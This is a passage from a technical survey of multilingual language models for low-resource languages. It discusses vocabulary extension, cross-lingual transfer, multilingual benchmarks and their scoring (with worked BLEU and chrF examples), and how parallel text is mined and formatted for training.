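| 0 | 2.25 | 32.50 | 8.62 | 20.12 |
| 100 | 2.19 | 28.75 | 4.96 | 14.02 |
| 1,600 | 1.93 | 26.40 | 2.78 | 1.82 |
| 51,200 | 1.45 | 17.79 | 1.70 | 1.14 |

Adding tokens to the vocabulary shortened the tokenized text as planned, but the translations got worse. Just 100 new tokens cut the Bengali score by almost a third. Lu and colleagues kept the original vocabulary for their full training run, which covered 102 languages. The test was harsh, though, because 10,000 sentence pairs give a model little chance to learn new embeddings. With 51,200 new tokens, there were about five for every sentence pair. The result shows that extending the vocabulary hurts translation when little training follows, but it doesn't show what would happen after training on billions of tokens.

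Smaller vocabulary additions have had mixed effects. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training of LLMs for Low-resource Languages*, Nag, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) continued training Llama 3 8B on at most 30,000 sentences in each of nine Indian languages, both with and without adding up to 300 new tokens to its vocabulary. For Telugu, the new tokens raised the chrF++ score for translation into English from 39.3 to 43.6, but for Konkani they lowered it from 36.3 to 31.5. For Santali, they improved summaries but made translation into English much worse. The researchers tried 100, 200 and 300 new tokens and reported the best result, so these figures probably overstate the benefit of adding tokens.

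For a 2024 translation competition, Liao and colleagues built a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens from Chinese, Japanese, Hindi and Icelandic text, merged it into that of Mistral 7B, and continued training the model on billions of tokens. They also entered a system based on Llama 3 with its vocabulary unchanged. The Llama system scored better on automatic measures in ten of the eleven translation directions, all except English to Hindi. Hindi was also the only language in the competition that Llama 3's tokenizer handled inefficiently. This is consistent with the new tokens having helped, but the two systems also differed in their base models and training text, and the team never compared the same model with and without the extra tokens.

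New tokens have to be trained on text in the language, and the languages that need them most have the least text. Hindi has enough for adding tokens to be a plausible remedy, but Bodo and Santali may not.

### Languages that share one model

A multilingual model's languages share the same parameters, so adding languages without enlarging the model can raise its loss in the existing ones. Researchers call this the "curse of multilinguality".

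Longpre and colleagues estimated its size by training models with different numbers of languages, parameters and tokens. They fitted the loss in a given language with the formula

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

Here K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens in the language concerned. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the loss from too little data. The fitted φ is 0.11, so each added language makes the shortage of parameters slightly worse. The fitted ψ is −0.04, so each added language also slightly reduces the data that the others need, an effect called cross-lingual transfer.

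To keep the loss steady when the number of languages K grows by a factor r, each term has to stay the same size. The model must therefore grow by a factor of r^(φ/α), while the tokens per language can shrink by a factor of r^(ψ/β). Four times as many languages require 1.4 times the parameters, 2.74 times the total tokens (32% fewer per language), and about 3.8 times the computation. Going from 50 languages to 51 requires a model about 0.5% larger and about 1.4% more text. These figures assume that every language supplies the same number of tokens and ignore repetition, so they apply better to adding a language like Dutch than one like Fijian.

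Some pairs of languages help each other more than others. Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained on one language with a model trained half on that language and half on another. Their transfer score is zero if the bilingual model needs twice as many tokens in total to reach the same loss, because the other language has then contributed nothing. The score is positive if the bilingual model needs fewer tokens and negative if it needs more. Using models with 2 billion parameters, they measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table.

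The average transfer score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that do not, so in models of this size adding a second language usually hurt performance. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, while Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language. Whether one language helped another also did not predict whether the benefit ran the other way. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) predicts a language's loss from the total transfer it receives from the rest of the training mix, and its predictions remained accurate on mixes not used to fit the formula.

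A mixture-of-experts model adds capacity with little extra computation per token. It stores several alternative versions of some layers, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Dag and colleagues trained 64 small models, some mixture-of-experts and some ordinary, with up to 590 million parameters in use for each token. Expanding from 12 languages to 200, while keeping the number of tokens for each of the original 12 the same, raised the average loss on those 12 by 0.080 in ordinary models and by 0.014 in models with 32 experts. A rise of 0.080 means the model gives the correct token about 8% less probability on average.

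In the largest of these models, training on 200 languages at first gave a lower loss than training on 12, but a higher loss later in training. Training on many languages seems to help while a model has seen little of each one and to hurt later. If so, a language that never gets past the early stage would benefit more than English from being trained alongside others.

Dag and colleagues expanded a 32-expert model from 50 languages to 200 and needed 1.92 times the computation to restore the average loss of the original 50. However, 32 of those 50 languages still had a higher loss than before, and a setting that restored all 50 took 2.32 times the computation. Both figures are well below the 3.8 times that Longpre and colleagues found for the same fourfold expansion, probably because Dag and colleagues gave the smaller languages fewer tokens and used a mixture-of-experts model.

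The curse of multilinguality may not be inevitable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model needs for representing meanings grows only logarithmically with the number of languages, so each doubling of languages adds the same fixed amount. In the paper's experiments, representations still got worse as languages were added, by an amount that depended on the data, the computation and the test. Models may therefore fall short because of how developers train them rather than because they run out of space. Model size still seems to matter in later training. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) tested the training that follows pre-training, and adding languages clearly lowered scores in only one case, a model with 0.6 billion parameters learning to call software tools.

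For a single small language, Longpre and colleagues' results favour continuing to train an existing multilingual model over starting from scratch. In eight languages, continued training gave a lower loss until training reached between 144 and 283 billion tokens, far more text than any low-resource language has.

### English in the middle layers

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, and after the last layer the model converts that list into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The logit lens, a method for looking inside a model, applies this final conversion to the lists from earlier layers. If h is the list after some layer and W the table of numbers used in the final conversion, the lens computes

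p = softmax(W × h)

where softmax turns the scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. In most models the researcher also rescales h first, as the model does at the end. The result is the word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

If a model translates the French "eau" into Swahili, the lens typically shows noise in the early layers, "water" in the middle layers and "maji" only near the end. Lu and colleagues cite several studies which found that models trained mostly on English often use it as an internal pivot, bringing inputs closer to English before producing the output.

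The lens's results are easy to overstate. The final conversion is fitted to the last layer, so noise in an early layer may only mean that the model stores information there in another form. The lens can also return only entries in the vocabulary, where "water" is a single token and many Burmese words are split into several. A representation of the idea of water that belongs to no particular language could therefore appear as the English word. Seeing "water" in a middle layer also does not prove that the model depends on it to produce "maji". Testing that would require changing the numbers in that layer and seeing whether the output changes.

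Other evidence, which doesn't rely on the lens, also supports the idea that languages share the middle layers. Dag and colleagues cite work on mixture-of-experts models in which the early and late layers sent different languages to different experts, while the middle layers used the same experts across languages. This doesn't show that the middle layers work in English.

If that picture is right, a model can fail on a weak language in its early layers or its late ones. The early layers may not convert a Swahili sentence into the shared form well enough for the model to use what it learned from English text. Or the early layers may succeed but the late layers may not be able to turn the answer back into good Swahili.

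### Understanding a language and writing it

When training data in a language is scarce, a model's ability to write in that language usually fails first. Nag and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on translation in both directions, before any further training and without examples in the prompt, and scored the output with chrF++.

| Language | From English into the language | From the language into English |
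|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 31.0 | 42.2 |
| Assamese | 15.9 | 30.3 |
| Konkani | 1.9 | 27.9 |
| Bodo | 0.9 | 18.4 |
| Santali | 0.6 | 18.8 |

The gap between the two columns is partly due to the measure, because almost any two English sentences share some letter sequences. The scores of about 18 for Bodo and Santali may therefore reflect very little understanding. The Konkani score of 27.9 is better evidence that the model could follow some of the text but could not write Konkani.

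The scores near zero probably mean that the model was not writing in the requested language. Konkani uses the same script as Hindi, so even clumsy Konkani should have matched more characters. After further training on at most 30,000 Konkani sentences, the score for translation into Konkani rose from 1.9 to 18.8. So few sentences are not enough to teach a model a language from nothing, so part of the gain probably came from learning which language and script to use.

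Writing in a low-resource language is harder for a model than classifying text in it. A model may need to recognise only a few names or borrowed words to sort a news story by topic, but to write a sentence it must choose the correct word, ending and order at every step, and it has seen few examples of any of them. Mistakes also become more likely as a sentence takes more tokens. If a model picks each token correctly 98% of the time, it will write a 20-token English sentence without a mistake 67% of the time, but a 120-token Burmese sentence only 9% of the time. The real difference is smaller because the later pieces of a word are easier to predict than the first.

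Azime and colleagues similarly found that translating from English or French into African languages is especially hard for models because it requires both understanding and writing. On tests in 14 African languages, GPT-4.1 sorted texts by topic with 84.8% accuracy, close to its 89.7% in English, but scored only 47.3 out of 100 when translating into those languages. A model can therefore perform nearly as well in a language as in English on tests that only require choosing a label, yet still write that language badly.

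## What Flores-200, SIB-200 and Taxi1500 measure

Three of the tests that Ji and colleagues used each cover more than 200 languages. Flores-200 tests translation, while SIB-200 and Taxi1500 test whether a model can recognise the topic of a sentence. Li and colleagues also used Flores-200 and SIB-200. A fourth test, Belebele, covers fewer languages and tests whether a model can answer questions about passages from Flores-200.

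| Test | Text | Languages | Task | Test items per language | Score | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flores-200 | Sentences from Wikimedia sites | 204 | Translate | 1,012 | BLEU, chrF++ | none |
| SIB-200 | About half of the published Flores-200 sentences | 205 | Choose one of seven topics | 204 | Accuracy | 14% |
| Taxi1500 | New Testament verses | 1,504 | Choose one of six topics | 111 | Macro-F1 or accuracy | 17% |
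| Belebele | Flores-200 passages | 122 | Choose one of four answers | 900 | Accuracy | 25% |

### The same sentences in 204 languages

Flores-200 is an expanded version of FLORES-101. For *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) collected 3,001 English sentences and had professional translators translate all of them into 101 languages. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a Meta project to build translation systems for about 200 languages, extended the set to 204 languages.

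*SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu et al., 2023) reports that the sentences in Flores-200 come from 842 articles on Wikinews, Wikijunior (books for children) and Wikivoyage (a travel guide). They are split into a development set of 997, a devtest set of 1,012 and an unpublished test set of 992, so researchers usually report scores on devtest.

Every sentence in Flores-200 exists in every language, so researchers can test translation in any of 41,412 directions. Ji and colleagues used the 408 into or out of English. The total of 204 languages counts some twice because they use two scripts, including Kashmiri, Central Kanuri and Chinese. For many languages, Flores-200 uses only one variety, such as Akuapem Twi or Ayacucho Quechua. A model that writes good Cusco Quechua, the variety Burkert and colleagues chose for M-GATE, would lose points against an Ayacucho reference.

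Meta's Flores-200 leaves out languages that are mainly oral, have no standard written form or have very few native speakers. As a result, the 205 languages in SIB-200, which adds the West African language N'Ko to the Flores list, include only 21 of the 2,191 languages in Joshi and colleagues' class 0. An average score on the low-resource languages in Flores-200 therefore describes performance on the better-documented low-resource languages.

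*No Language Left Behind* classifies a language as low-resource if it has fewer than 1 million public sentence pairs with any other language in the set. Under this rule, 150 languages are low-resource, including Tamil, Urdu and Norwegian Bokmål, while Zulu, Swahili and Maltese are high-resource. Ji and colleagues group the Flores results by their own tiers instead.

### Scoring one translation by hand

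BLEU compares a model's output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same sentence. For each n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, counting no sequence more often than the reference contains it. Let c be the number of words in the output and r the number in the reference. Then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output length c is at least the reference length r, and e^(1 − r/c) if the output is shorter. Without it, a model could score well by outputting only the words most likely to match the reference. Researchers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100.

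Suppose the reference is "The boat left the village at dawn" and a model writes "The boat left the village at dusk". Both sentences have seven words.

| Sequence length | Sequences in the output | Also in the reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 6 | 0.857 |
| 2 words | 6 | 5 | 0.833 |
| 3 words | 5 | 4 | 0.800 |
| 4 words | 4 | 3 | 0.750 |

The product of the four shares is 0.429, and its fourth root is 0.809. The lengths match, so the brevity penalty (BP) is 1 and the BLEU score is 80.9.

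chrF works with sequences of one to six characters, usually ignoring spaces. P is the average share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference, and R is the average share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. The usual version gives R more weight:

chrF = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

In the example, 24 of the 27 single letters match, as do 23 of the 26 pairs, and so on down to 19 of the 22 six-letter sequences. These six fractions average 0.877. Because both sentences have 27 letters, P and R are equal and chrF is 87.7. chrF++ adds sequences of one and two words to the averages, which lowers the score to 86.9.

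The model got the time of day wrong and still scored above 80 on both measures. A correct translation can score much lower. "At dawn the boat departed from the village" shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so p₃ and the whole product are zero. Scoring programs usually replace such zeros with small numbers, and the setting Li and colleagues used would give a BLEU score of 19.1. The chrF++ score is higher, at 61.6, because most of the letters still match.

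Real scores are less erratic because the program adds up the counts for all 1,012 sentences before calculating a score, but the bias against paraphrase remains. Burkert and colleagues point out that overlap measures match human judgement only imperfectly, particularly for good translations and low-resource languages.

### Scores in different target languages

Finnish and English translations that both have a BLEU score of 30 are not necessarily equally good. Finnish expresses "in our house" in one word, "talossamme". If a model writes "talossanne" ("in your house"), no word matches, whereas the same mistake in English leaves two of the three words intact. Comparing character sequences instead of words reduces the difference, because eight of the ten letters in the Finnish word are still correct.

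Character measures also distort comparisons between languages. Six English letters make up about one word, while six Chinese characters can make up a whole phrase, so long matches are harder to achieve in Chinese. BLEU counts matching sequences of words or smaller units, but Chinese, Thai and Khmer do not put spaces between words. Li and colleagues split all the text with one shared tokenizer made for Flores-200, which lets them compute BLEU for every language, though it breaks some languages into far smaller pieces than others.

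Comparing two models in the same target language avoids these problems, as does comparing one model before and after continual pre-training. The gap between languages is much less reliable when models translate out of English, because S_high and S_low then average scores that do not share a unit. Scores for translation into English are easier to compare, since every output is in English and every source language has the same reference sentences. Even then, the comparison depends on the source sentences having been translated equally well into each language.

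### Seven topics for 1,004 sentences

For SIB-200, four of the paper's authors, all native English speakers, labelled the 2,009 published Flores sentences by topic, taking up to a minute over each. They began with 15 categories, including one for sentences with no clear topic, such as one about the number of protesters in Berlin. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Two labelled a sentence about the heart pumping blood as science and two as health. The lead annotator settled 314 such conflicts.

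Adelani and colleagues then dropped the small categories, along with "nature", which overlapped with science and geography and made their classifiers worse. The final dataset has 1,004 sentences, each labeled with one of seven topics: science/technology, travel, politics, sports, health, entertainment and geography. They split these into 701 for training, 99 for development and 204 for testing. The Flores sentences are aligned across languages, so each translation takes the label of its English original.

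A model that guessed uniformly would score 14%, but one that always answered "science/technology" would score 25%, because 51 of the 204 test sentences are on that topic.

The best classifier that Adelani and colleagues trained on SIB-200 reached 92.1% accuracy in English, which is probably close to the limit given how often the annotators disagreed. A small network with no pre-training averaged 62.8% across languages, using little more than which words appeared in a sentence. It was trained on 701 labelled sentences in each language, far more than the three examples in a typical prompt. Still, a model can score about 60% on SIB-200 by recognising words such as "match" or "parliament", without following the sentence.

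### How a base model chooses a label

Researchers test a base model on topic classification by having it complete a sentence whose last word is missing. Ji and colleagues' prompt for SIB-200 lists the seven topics, shows three solved examples, quotes the new sentence and stops just before the topic. The model's answer is the label to which it gives the highest probability as the next piece of text.

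If a sentence describes a football match and the model gives "sports" a probability of 0.21, "entertainment" 0.06 and "politics" 0.02, its answer is "sports", even though most of the remaining probability goes to words that aren't labels. The model doesn't have to write anything in the language being tested, so it can't fail by switching to another language. Li and colleagues rank labels in a similar way, so language mixing doesn't affect their classification scores.

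Ranking can also favor a label regardless of the sentence. A model may give "science" a high probability after almost any sentence because the word is common or comes first in the list of topics. If the sentence adds little evidence, this bias decides the answer. One remedy is to divide each label's probability by the probability the model gives it when the sentence is blank. The three examples add another bias, because they can show at most three of the seven topics.

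Prompts can affect scores more than the choice of model does. On SIB-200, GPT-4 averaged 48.7% without solved examples in Adelani and colleagues' tests. Llama 3 8B, which is much smaller and generally weaker, averaged 63.7% with three examples and label ranking in Ji and colleagues' tests. Few people would take this as evidence that Llama 3 8B knows more languages. Ji and colleagues took the number of examples from the tests of Llama 2, where it had worked well in high-resource languages, and did not look for a better number.

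Translation scores also depend on the set-up, mainly on where the program cuts off the output. If a model correctly translates a sentence as "The boat left the village at dawn" but then adds 14 stray words in another language, its BLEU score falls from 100 to 27.7. Cutting the output at the first line break might restore the full score. Whether that is fair depends on what the evaluation is for, because a user would see the stray words.

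### Bible verses in 1,504 languages

The Bible has aligned translations in far more languages than any other text. *Taxi1500* (Ma, Imani and colleagues, 2023) uses them to test topic classification in languages that have almost no other test. Three annotators agreed on six topics after earlier lists proved too abstract or contained topics that overlapped. Crowd workers in the United States then labelled 1,077 English verses from the New Testament. Each verse received ten votes, and ties were broken at random. The same verse in every other language takes the English verse's label.

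Ma and colleagues kept the 1,504 languages that had at least 900 of the verses. Each language has about 860 verses for training, 106 for development and 111 for testing. Copyright prevents them from distributing all of the translations, so the freely available part covers 670 languages.

Taxi1500's labels are less certain than those of most topic tests. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.44 for all 1,077 verses. It rose to 0.83 for the 233 verses on which at least nine of the ten workers agreed, but Ma and colleagues kept the full set to have enough data. Some labels depend on doctrine as much as on language. For example, a verse promising everlasting life to believers is labeled faith, and one in which the Father gives all things to the Son is labeled grace.

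The classes are also uneven. The table gives the score of a model that always answers with the same label, assuming that the 111 test verses have the same class balance as the full set.

| Topic | Verses | Accuracy if always chosen | Macro-F1 if always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 281 | 26.1% | 0.07 |
| Faith | 260 | 24.1% | 0.06 |
| Description | 184 | 17.1% | 0.05 |
| Sin | 153 | 14.2% | 0.04 |
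| Grace | 140 | 13.0% | 0.04 |
| Violence | 59 | 5.5% | 0.02 |

Ma and colleagues use macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the six classes. A model that gives the same answer every time scores zero on five of the classes, so its macro-F1 is very low. Its accuracy, the metric Ji and colleagues report, can be as high as 26%.

Ma and colleagues trained XLM-R-Large, a model pre-trained on about 100 languages, on the English verses in Taxi1500 and tested it on the other languages. In many languages outside its pre-training data, the model seems to have given the same answer every time, since its macro-F1 was 0.05, exactly the score for labeling every verse "description".

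Models score far below perfect on Taxi1500 even in languages they were trained on. A smaller version of XLM-R, trained on all the labelled verses in the test language, averaged only 0.54 in ten languages from its original training data and 0.45 in ten that were not in it. Ma and colleagues also argue that classifying the topics requires some understanding of meaning, because a classifier that only counted words did very badly. That evidence is weak because they trained the classifier on English and tested it in other languages, where it could recognise few words whatever the task.

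### What a lead of three points means

In low-resource languages, the 7-to-10-billion-parameter models that Ji and colleagues compared score between 8% and 27% on Taxi1500. Uniform guessing scores 17%, and always answering "recommendation", whatever the verse, scores 26%, about the same as the best of these models.

BLOOMZ, an older multilingual model, scores between 16.9% and 17.0% in every group of languages, from the best resourced to the worst. A model that understood the verses at all would do better in German than in a language with under a million tokens of text, so BLOOMZ was probably guessing or giving nearly the same answer each time. Its gap between high-resource and low-resource languages is close to zero, but this doesn't show that it performs well in low-resource languages.

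Three points amount to about three more correct verses out of 111. For a single language, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n items is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 25% accuracy on 111 test examples, the standard error is 4.1 points, so a three-point lead in one language could easily be luck.

Averaging over Taxi1500's 1,504 languages removes only part of the sampling error, because all of them use the same verses. If a model's answers to the same verse were uncorrelated across languages, the standard error of the average would be about 0.1 points. With a correlation of 0.1 it would be 1.3 points, and with a correlation of 0.5 it would be 2.9. Two models tested on the same verses share some of this error, so the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score. How much more reliable can't be calculated without the individual answers.

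The main difficulty is that a model can gain three points without reading any better, and a larger sample would not fix this. If a model that guesses uniformly switches a third of its answers to "recommendation", its score rises by about three points. Further training could easily cause such a shift, since it changes the probability the model assigns to each English label. "Recommendation" also comes first in Ji and colleagues' prompt.

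Such a lead would be convincing if it came with a rise in macro-F1, a count of how often the model gave each label, or scores well above 26%. Llama 3 8B reaches 32% in the high-resource group, which suggests that it classifies some of the verses there by their content.

The gap between guessing and the best scores is wider on SIB-200, so differences on it are easier to interpret. With 204 sentences and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error for one language is still 3.4 points. Here too, the sentences are the same in every language. A drop to about 25% may mean that the model is answering "science/technology" every time.

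### Tests that share their text

Belebele is a reading test in 122 language variants. A model reads a passage from Flores-200 and a question about it, then chooses one of four answers. The same 900 questions are used in every language, so scores can be compared across languages. Random guessing gives 25%, and Llama 2 7B averages 26%.

Azime and colleagues note that Belebele, SIB-200 and the usual translation test all come from Flores-200. A model that improves on all three has improved at several skills on one body of text, so the three results are not independent evidence that it would improve on other text, such as medical leaflets or text messages. A bad translation in Flores-200 can also distort all three scores.

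Native speakers have found errors in the Flores translations. In 2024 Abdulmumin and colleagues published corrections to the Hausa, Northern Sotho, Tsonga and Zulu versions. In 2025 Taguchi and colleagues asked speakers to check the Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani versions, and many of the translations fell short of the 90% quality standard claimed for Flores. Such errors lower a good model's score, and if they are more common in low-resource languages, the tests exaggerate the performance gap.

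Taguchi and colleagues' checkers also found many of the sentences too specialised and too focused on the English-speaking world. The sentences contain so many names that a system could earn a noticeable BLEU score just by copying them from the English. This affects topic labels less, but the choice of topics still reflects what English-language Wikimedia editors wrote about. Skorobogat and colleagues cite work showing that translated tests predict human judgements of a model less well than locally written tests do.

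Taxi1500 avoids Flores text, but it draws only on the Bible, which is an unusual domain. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that models may exploit religious keywords. The Bible also makes up much of the available training text for many small languages, so a model may perform far better on Bible verses than on other text in the same language.

### Tests that end up in the training data

A test published on the web can end up in later training data, and a model that has seen the questions and answers can score well from memory. Burkert and colleagues point out that researchers can sometimes detect this leakage but cannot undo it, and that the risk grows as a test ages.

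The English sentences in Flores-200 came from public websites that developers commonly use for training, so a model translating into English may partly recall the original sentence. Since all the languages share the same English originals, memorising one sentence could raise the score for dozens of source languages.

The Taxi1500 verses are almost certainly in the training data for many languages. The topic labels are much less likely to be, so a model probably cannot recall the answers. Familiarity with the verses may still raise its score, particularly after training on parallel text. If that text includes Bible translations, it pairs the test verses with their English versions. Removing the 1,077 verses from the training text would show whether a gain on Taxi1500 came partly from this familiarity.

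### Replacements

Researchers have responded to leakage in two main ways. Burkert and colleagues keep the M-GATE items private and publish only the scores and some examples, so outsiders cannot check the items or run the test themselves. Skorobogat and colleagues assembled new texts for their round-trip test, which avoids leakage until those texts also spread across the web. They also judge Flores-200 too easy for leading models, though it is not too easy for an 8-billion-parameter base model translating into Wolof.

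Round-trip tests also avoid faulty reference translations. For African languages, AfroBench-Lite tests seven tasks in 14 languages, including mathematics and recognising what a user wants. Adelani and colleagues offer a harder version of SIB-200 with 14 topics. It lowers the score expected from guessing and restores sentences on topics they had dropped, but all its sentences still come from Flores-200.

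The replacements with new text all cover far fewer languages. M-GATE has 29 target languages, compared with 204 in Flores-200, and many of the languages in SIB-200 had no earlier public test of understanding. Researchers who train a model on 500 languages therefore still depend on Flores-200, SIB-200 and Taxi1500 to evaluate it in most of them.

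## How parallel text is collected and turned into training sequences

To train a model on parallel text, someone must first collect sentences in the low-resource language along with their translations. Such pairs run to billions of words for a few dozen languages, but for more than a thousand others the main source is the Bible.

### Where the pairs come from

Some institutions publish the same text in two languages as part of their work. The parliament of Nunavut, in northern Canada, publishes its debates in Inuktitut and English, and researchers have aligned them sentence by sentence. Volunteers also create sentence pairs on Tatoeba, where they translate each other's example sentences into about 400 languages.

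OPUS is a public archive of many collections of parallel text, and their content varies widely. To get Thai-English pairs, Nguyen and colleagues combined ten public collections, including film subtitles, TED talks, translations of the Bible and the Quran, and the menu labels of two free desktop systems.

The Bible provides parallel text in more languages than any other source because its verses are numbered, so a program can align two translations by verse number without knowing either language. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta project to build translation models for about 1,600 languages. The table lists the project's main human-made and mined sources of translations, with approximate figures.

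| Source | Sentences or entries | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Bible translations | 600 million | 1,600 |
| PanLex, a collection of dictionaries | 2 billion | 1,000 |
| A rebuilt version of the training text for Meta's earlier 200-language system | 500 million | 200 |
| Collections that each cover many languages | 55 million | 500 |
| Tatoeba | 25 million | 500 |
| Collections on one language or a few related ones | 8 million | 100 |

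The Bible figure averages 375,000 sentences per language, about twelve times the number of verses in a whole Bible, so the total must count many verses more than once, in different translations or language pairings. Alastruey and colleagues also warn that the text covers a narrow subject and is often old and formal. They think a model can safely learn to understand such language but will write unnaturally if it learns to imitate it.

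### Finding translations by comparing embeddings

Most of the largest collections come from mining, in which a program searches the web for sentences that are translations of each other. *CCMatrix* (2019) did this with LASER, a neural network that turns a sentence in any of its languages into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. LASER is the input-processing component of a translation system trained on many language pairs. The system uses this one component for every input language and translates from the embeddings it produces, so sentences with the same meaning end up with similar embeddings.

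The program then compares sentences by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Some projects first match whole documents, for example by their web addresses, and compare only the sentences inside them. Global mining compares every sentence in one language with every sentence in the other. Meta's No Language Left Behind project (NLLB) searched 21.5 billion English sentences this way. Comparing each of them with 28 million sentences in Papiamento, a Caribbean creole, would take about 600 quadrillion comparisons, so programs compress the embeddings and search only for approximate nearest neighbours.

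A fixed cut-off for similarity works badly because some sentences are close to almost everything. *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (2018) proposed judging each pair against its neighbourhood instead. *Bitext Mining Using Distilled Sentence Representations for Low-Resource Languages* (2022) gives several versions of the score. In the ratio version,

score(x, y) = cos(x, y) / ½ × (A(x) + A(y))

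where the whole of ½ × (A(x) + A(y)) is the divisor, A(x) is the average similarity between sentence x and its k nearest neighbours in the other language, and A(y) is the same for y. The NLLB project used k = 4 and kept pairs that scored at least 1.06. An example with invented numbers shows the effect.

| Candidate pair | Similarity | Average for neighbours | Score | Kept at 1.06? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
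| "Click here for more" and a similar stock phrase | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.03 | No |
| "The ferry to Gozo sank in 1948" and its translation | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.27 | Yes |

A fixed cut-off of 0.75 would have kept the stock phrase and discarded the real translation. *WikiMatrix* (2019), which mined Wikipedia, calculates the score in both directions, so the search gives the same pairs whichever language it starts from.

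### How mining goes wrong

The margin method recovered the 11.3 million known sentence pairs in a United Nations collection with a precision of up to 85%, so at least 15% of the pairs it proposed were wrong. False matches are more likely on the web, because most sentences there have no translation, whereas every sentence in the United Nations collection has one.

Many wrongly matched sentences differ only in a detail. "The clinic opens at nine" and a Swahili sentence meaning "The clinic opens at ten" have very similar embeddings, so they can be paired by mistake. A model that trains on enough such pairs learns to translate numbers inaccurately. Machine-translated pages are another problem. They tend to be literal, which probably makes them easy to match, and Thompson and colleagues' results suggest that they are common in smaller languages.

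A looser cut-off yields more sentence pairs, but the added pairs are worse. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) mined French-English pairs at different fixed cut-offs and trained small translation systems on them. A strict cut-off gave 3.3 million pairs and a BLEU score of 37.3, close to the 38.1 from the same number of pairs in a standard collection. A loose cut-off gave 9.1 million pairs but a BLEU score of 33.7.

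The main difficulty for low-resource languages is the encoder, the network that produces the embeddings. The NLLB project trained new encoders for 148 languages. Each learned to give a sentence the same embedding that an existing encoder gave its English translation, so the method needs some parallel text before it can find more.

Papiamento and Tamashek, a Berber language of the Sahara, each had about 10,000 existing sentence pairs or fewer. For Papiamento, the team added the closely related Spanish and Portuguese to the encoder's training. It mined 7.3 million pairs, and a translation system trained with them scored 40.9 BLEU into English. The Tamashek encoder matched 24% of the Flores-200 test sentences to the wrong English sentence. Mining only 23,000 Tamashek sentences in the Latin alphabet produced 240,000 pairs, or about ten English sentences for each Tamashek one, and the resulting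 system scored 1.2 BLEU. Mining therefore helps most for languages that already have plenty of monolingual text.

### Who has parallel text

Ji and colleagues built the MaLA translation corpus by merging Lego-MT, a collection based on OPUS, with the NLLB data and about a dozen other sources. The corpus has 2,507 language pairs and about 426 billion words, counted by splitting the text at spaces.

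| Words per language pair | Pairs | Total words | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 billion | 4 | 85 billion | 20% |
| 1 to 10 billion | 83 | 210 billion | 49% |
| 500 million to 1 billion | 67 | 47 billion | 11% |
| 100 to 500 million | 281 | 64 billion | 15% |
| 10 to 100 million | 508 | 20 billion | 5% |
| 1 to 10 million | 655 | 2.5 billion | 0.6% |
| Under 1 million | 909 | 0.18 billion | 0.04% |

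The 87 largest language pairs hold about 69% of the text, while the 909 smallest average about 200,000 words each. Merging datasets helped the smallest pairs only a little, since the NLLB data alone has 1,154 pairs below 1 million words. The 500 or so languages in the corpus could form about 125,000 pairs, so 98% of the possible pairs have no text. A model has to connect most of these pairs through a third language, usually English.

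Alastruey and colleagues classify languages by their number of parallel documents, most of which are single sentences. They call a language low-resource if it has between 40,000 and 1 million documents, and extremely low-resource if it has between 1,000 and 40,000. Of the 1,561 language varieties in their Bible test, 1,289 are extremely low-resource. Their model's translation quality changes noticeably at both 1 million and 40,000 documents. One Bible plus one other small source provides roughly 40,000 documents.

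Ji and colleagues removed duplicates and any line that repeated a word or character more than five times in a row. When they could not tell which side of a pair was the original, they usually recorded a high-resource language such as English as the source, so the "source" label does not reliably show the direction of translation. They trained on a sample of the corpus that gives more weight to smaller languages, and most of the sample comes from medium-resource pairs.

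### From a pair to a training sequence

Continual pre-training (CPT) treats a sentence pair as ordinary text. In the layout that Ji and colleagues use, an English-Swahili pair looks like this:

`[eng_Latn]: The boat left at dawn. [swa_Latn]: Mashua iliondoka alfajiri.`

The labels give the language and the script. The loss counts the prediction of every token, including those in the labels and the English, as it does for any other text. The table shows each Swahili word in the pair as one token, although a real tokenizer would probably split these words.

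| Part of the sequence | Counts in the loss? | What helps the model predict it |
|---|---|---|
| `[eng_Latn]:` | Yes, apart from the first token of the whole sequence | The layout of earlier pairs |
| The boat left at dawn. | Yes | The earlier English words |
| `[swa_Latn]:` | Yes | The layout of earlier pairs |
| Mashua | Yes | "boat" |
| iliondoka | Yes | "left", and the Swahili noun before it |
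| alfajiri | Yes | "dawn" |

Call the English sentence x and the Swahili sentence y. Leaving out the labels, the pair adds this amount to the loss, before averaging over tokens:

−ln p(x) − ln p(y | x)

If the same two sentences appeared in separate monolingual documents, they would add

−ln p(x) − ln p(y)

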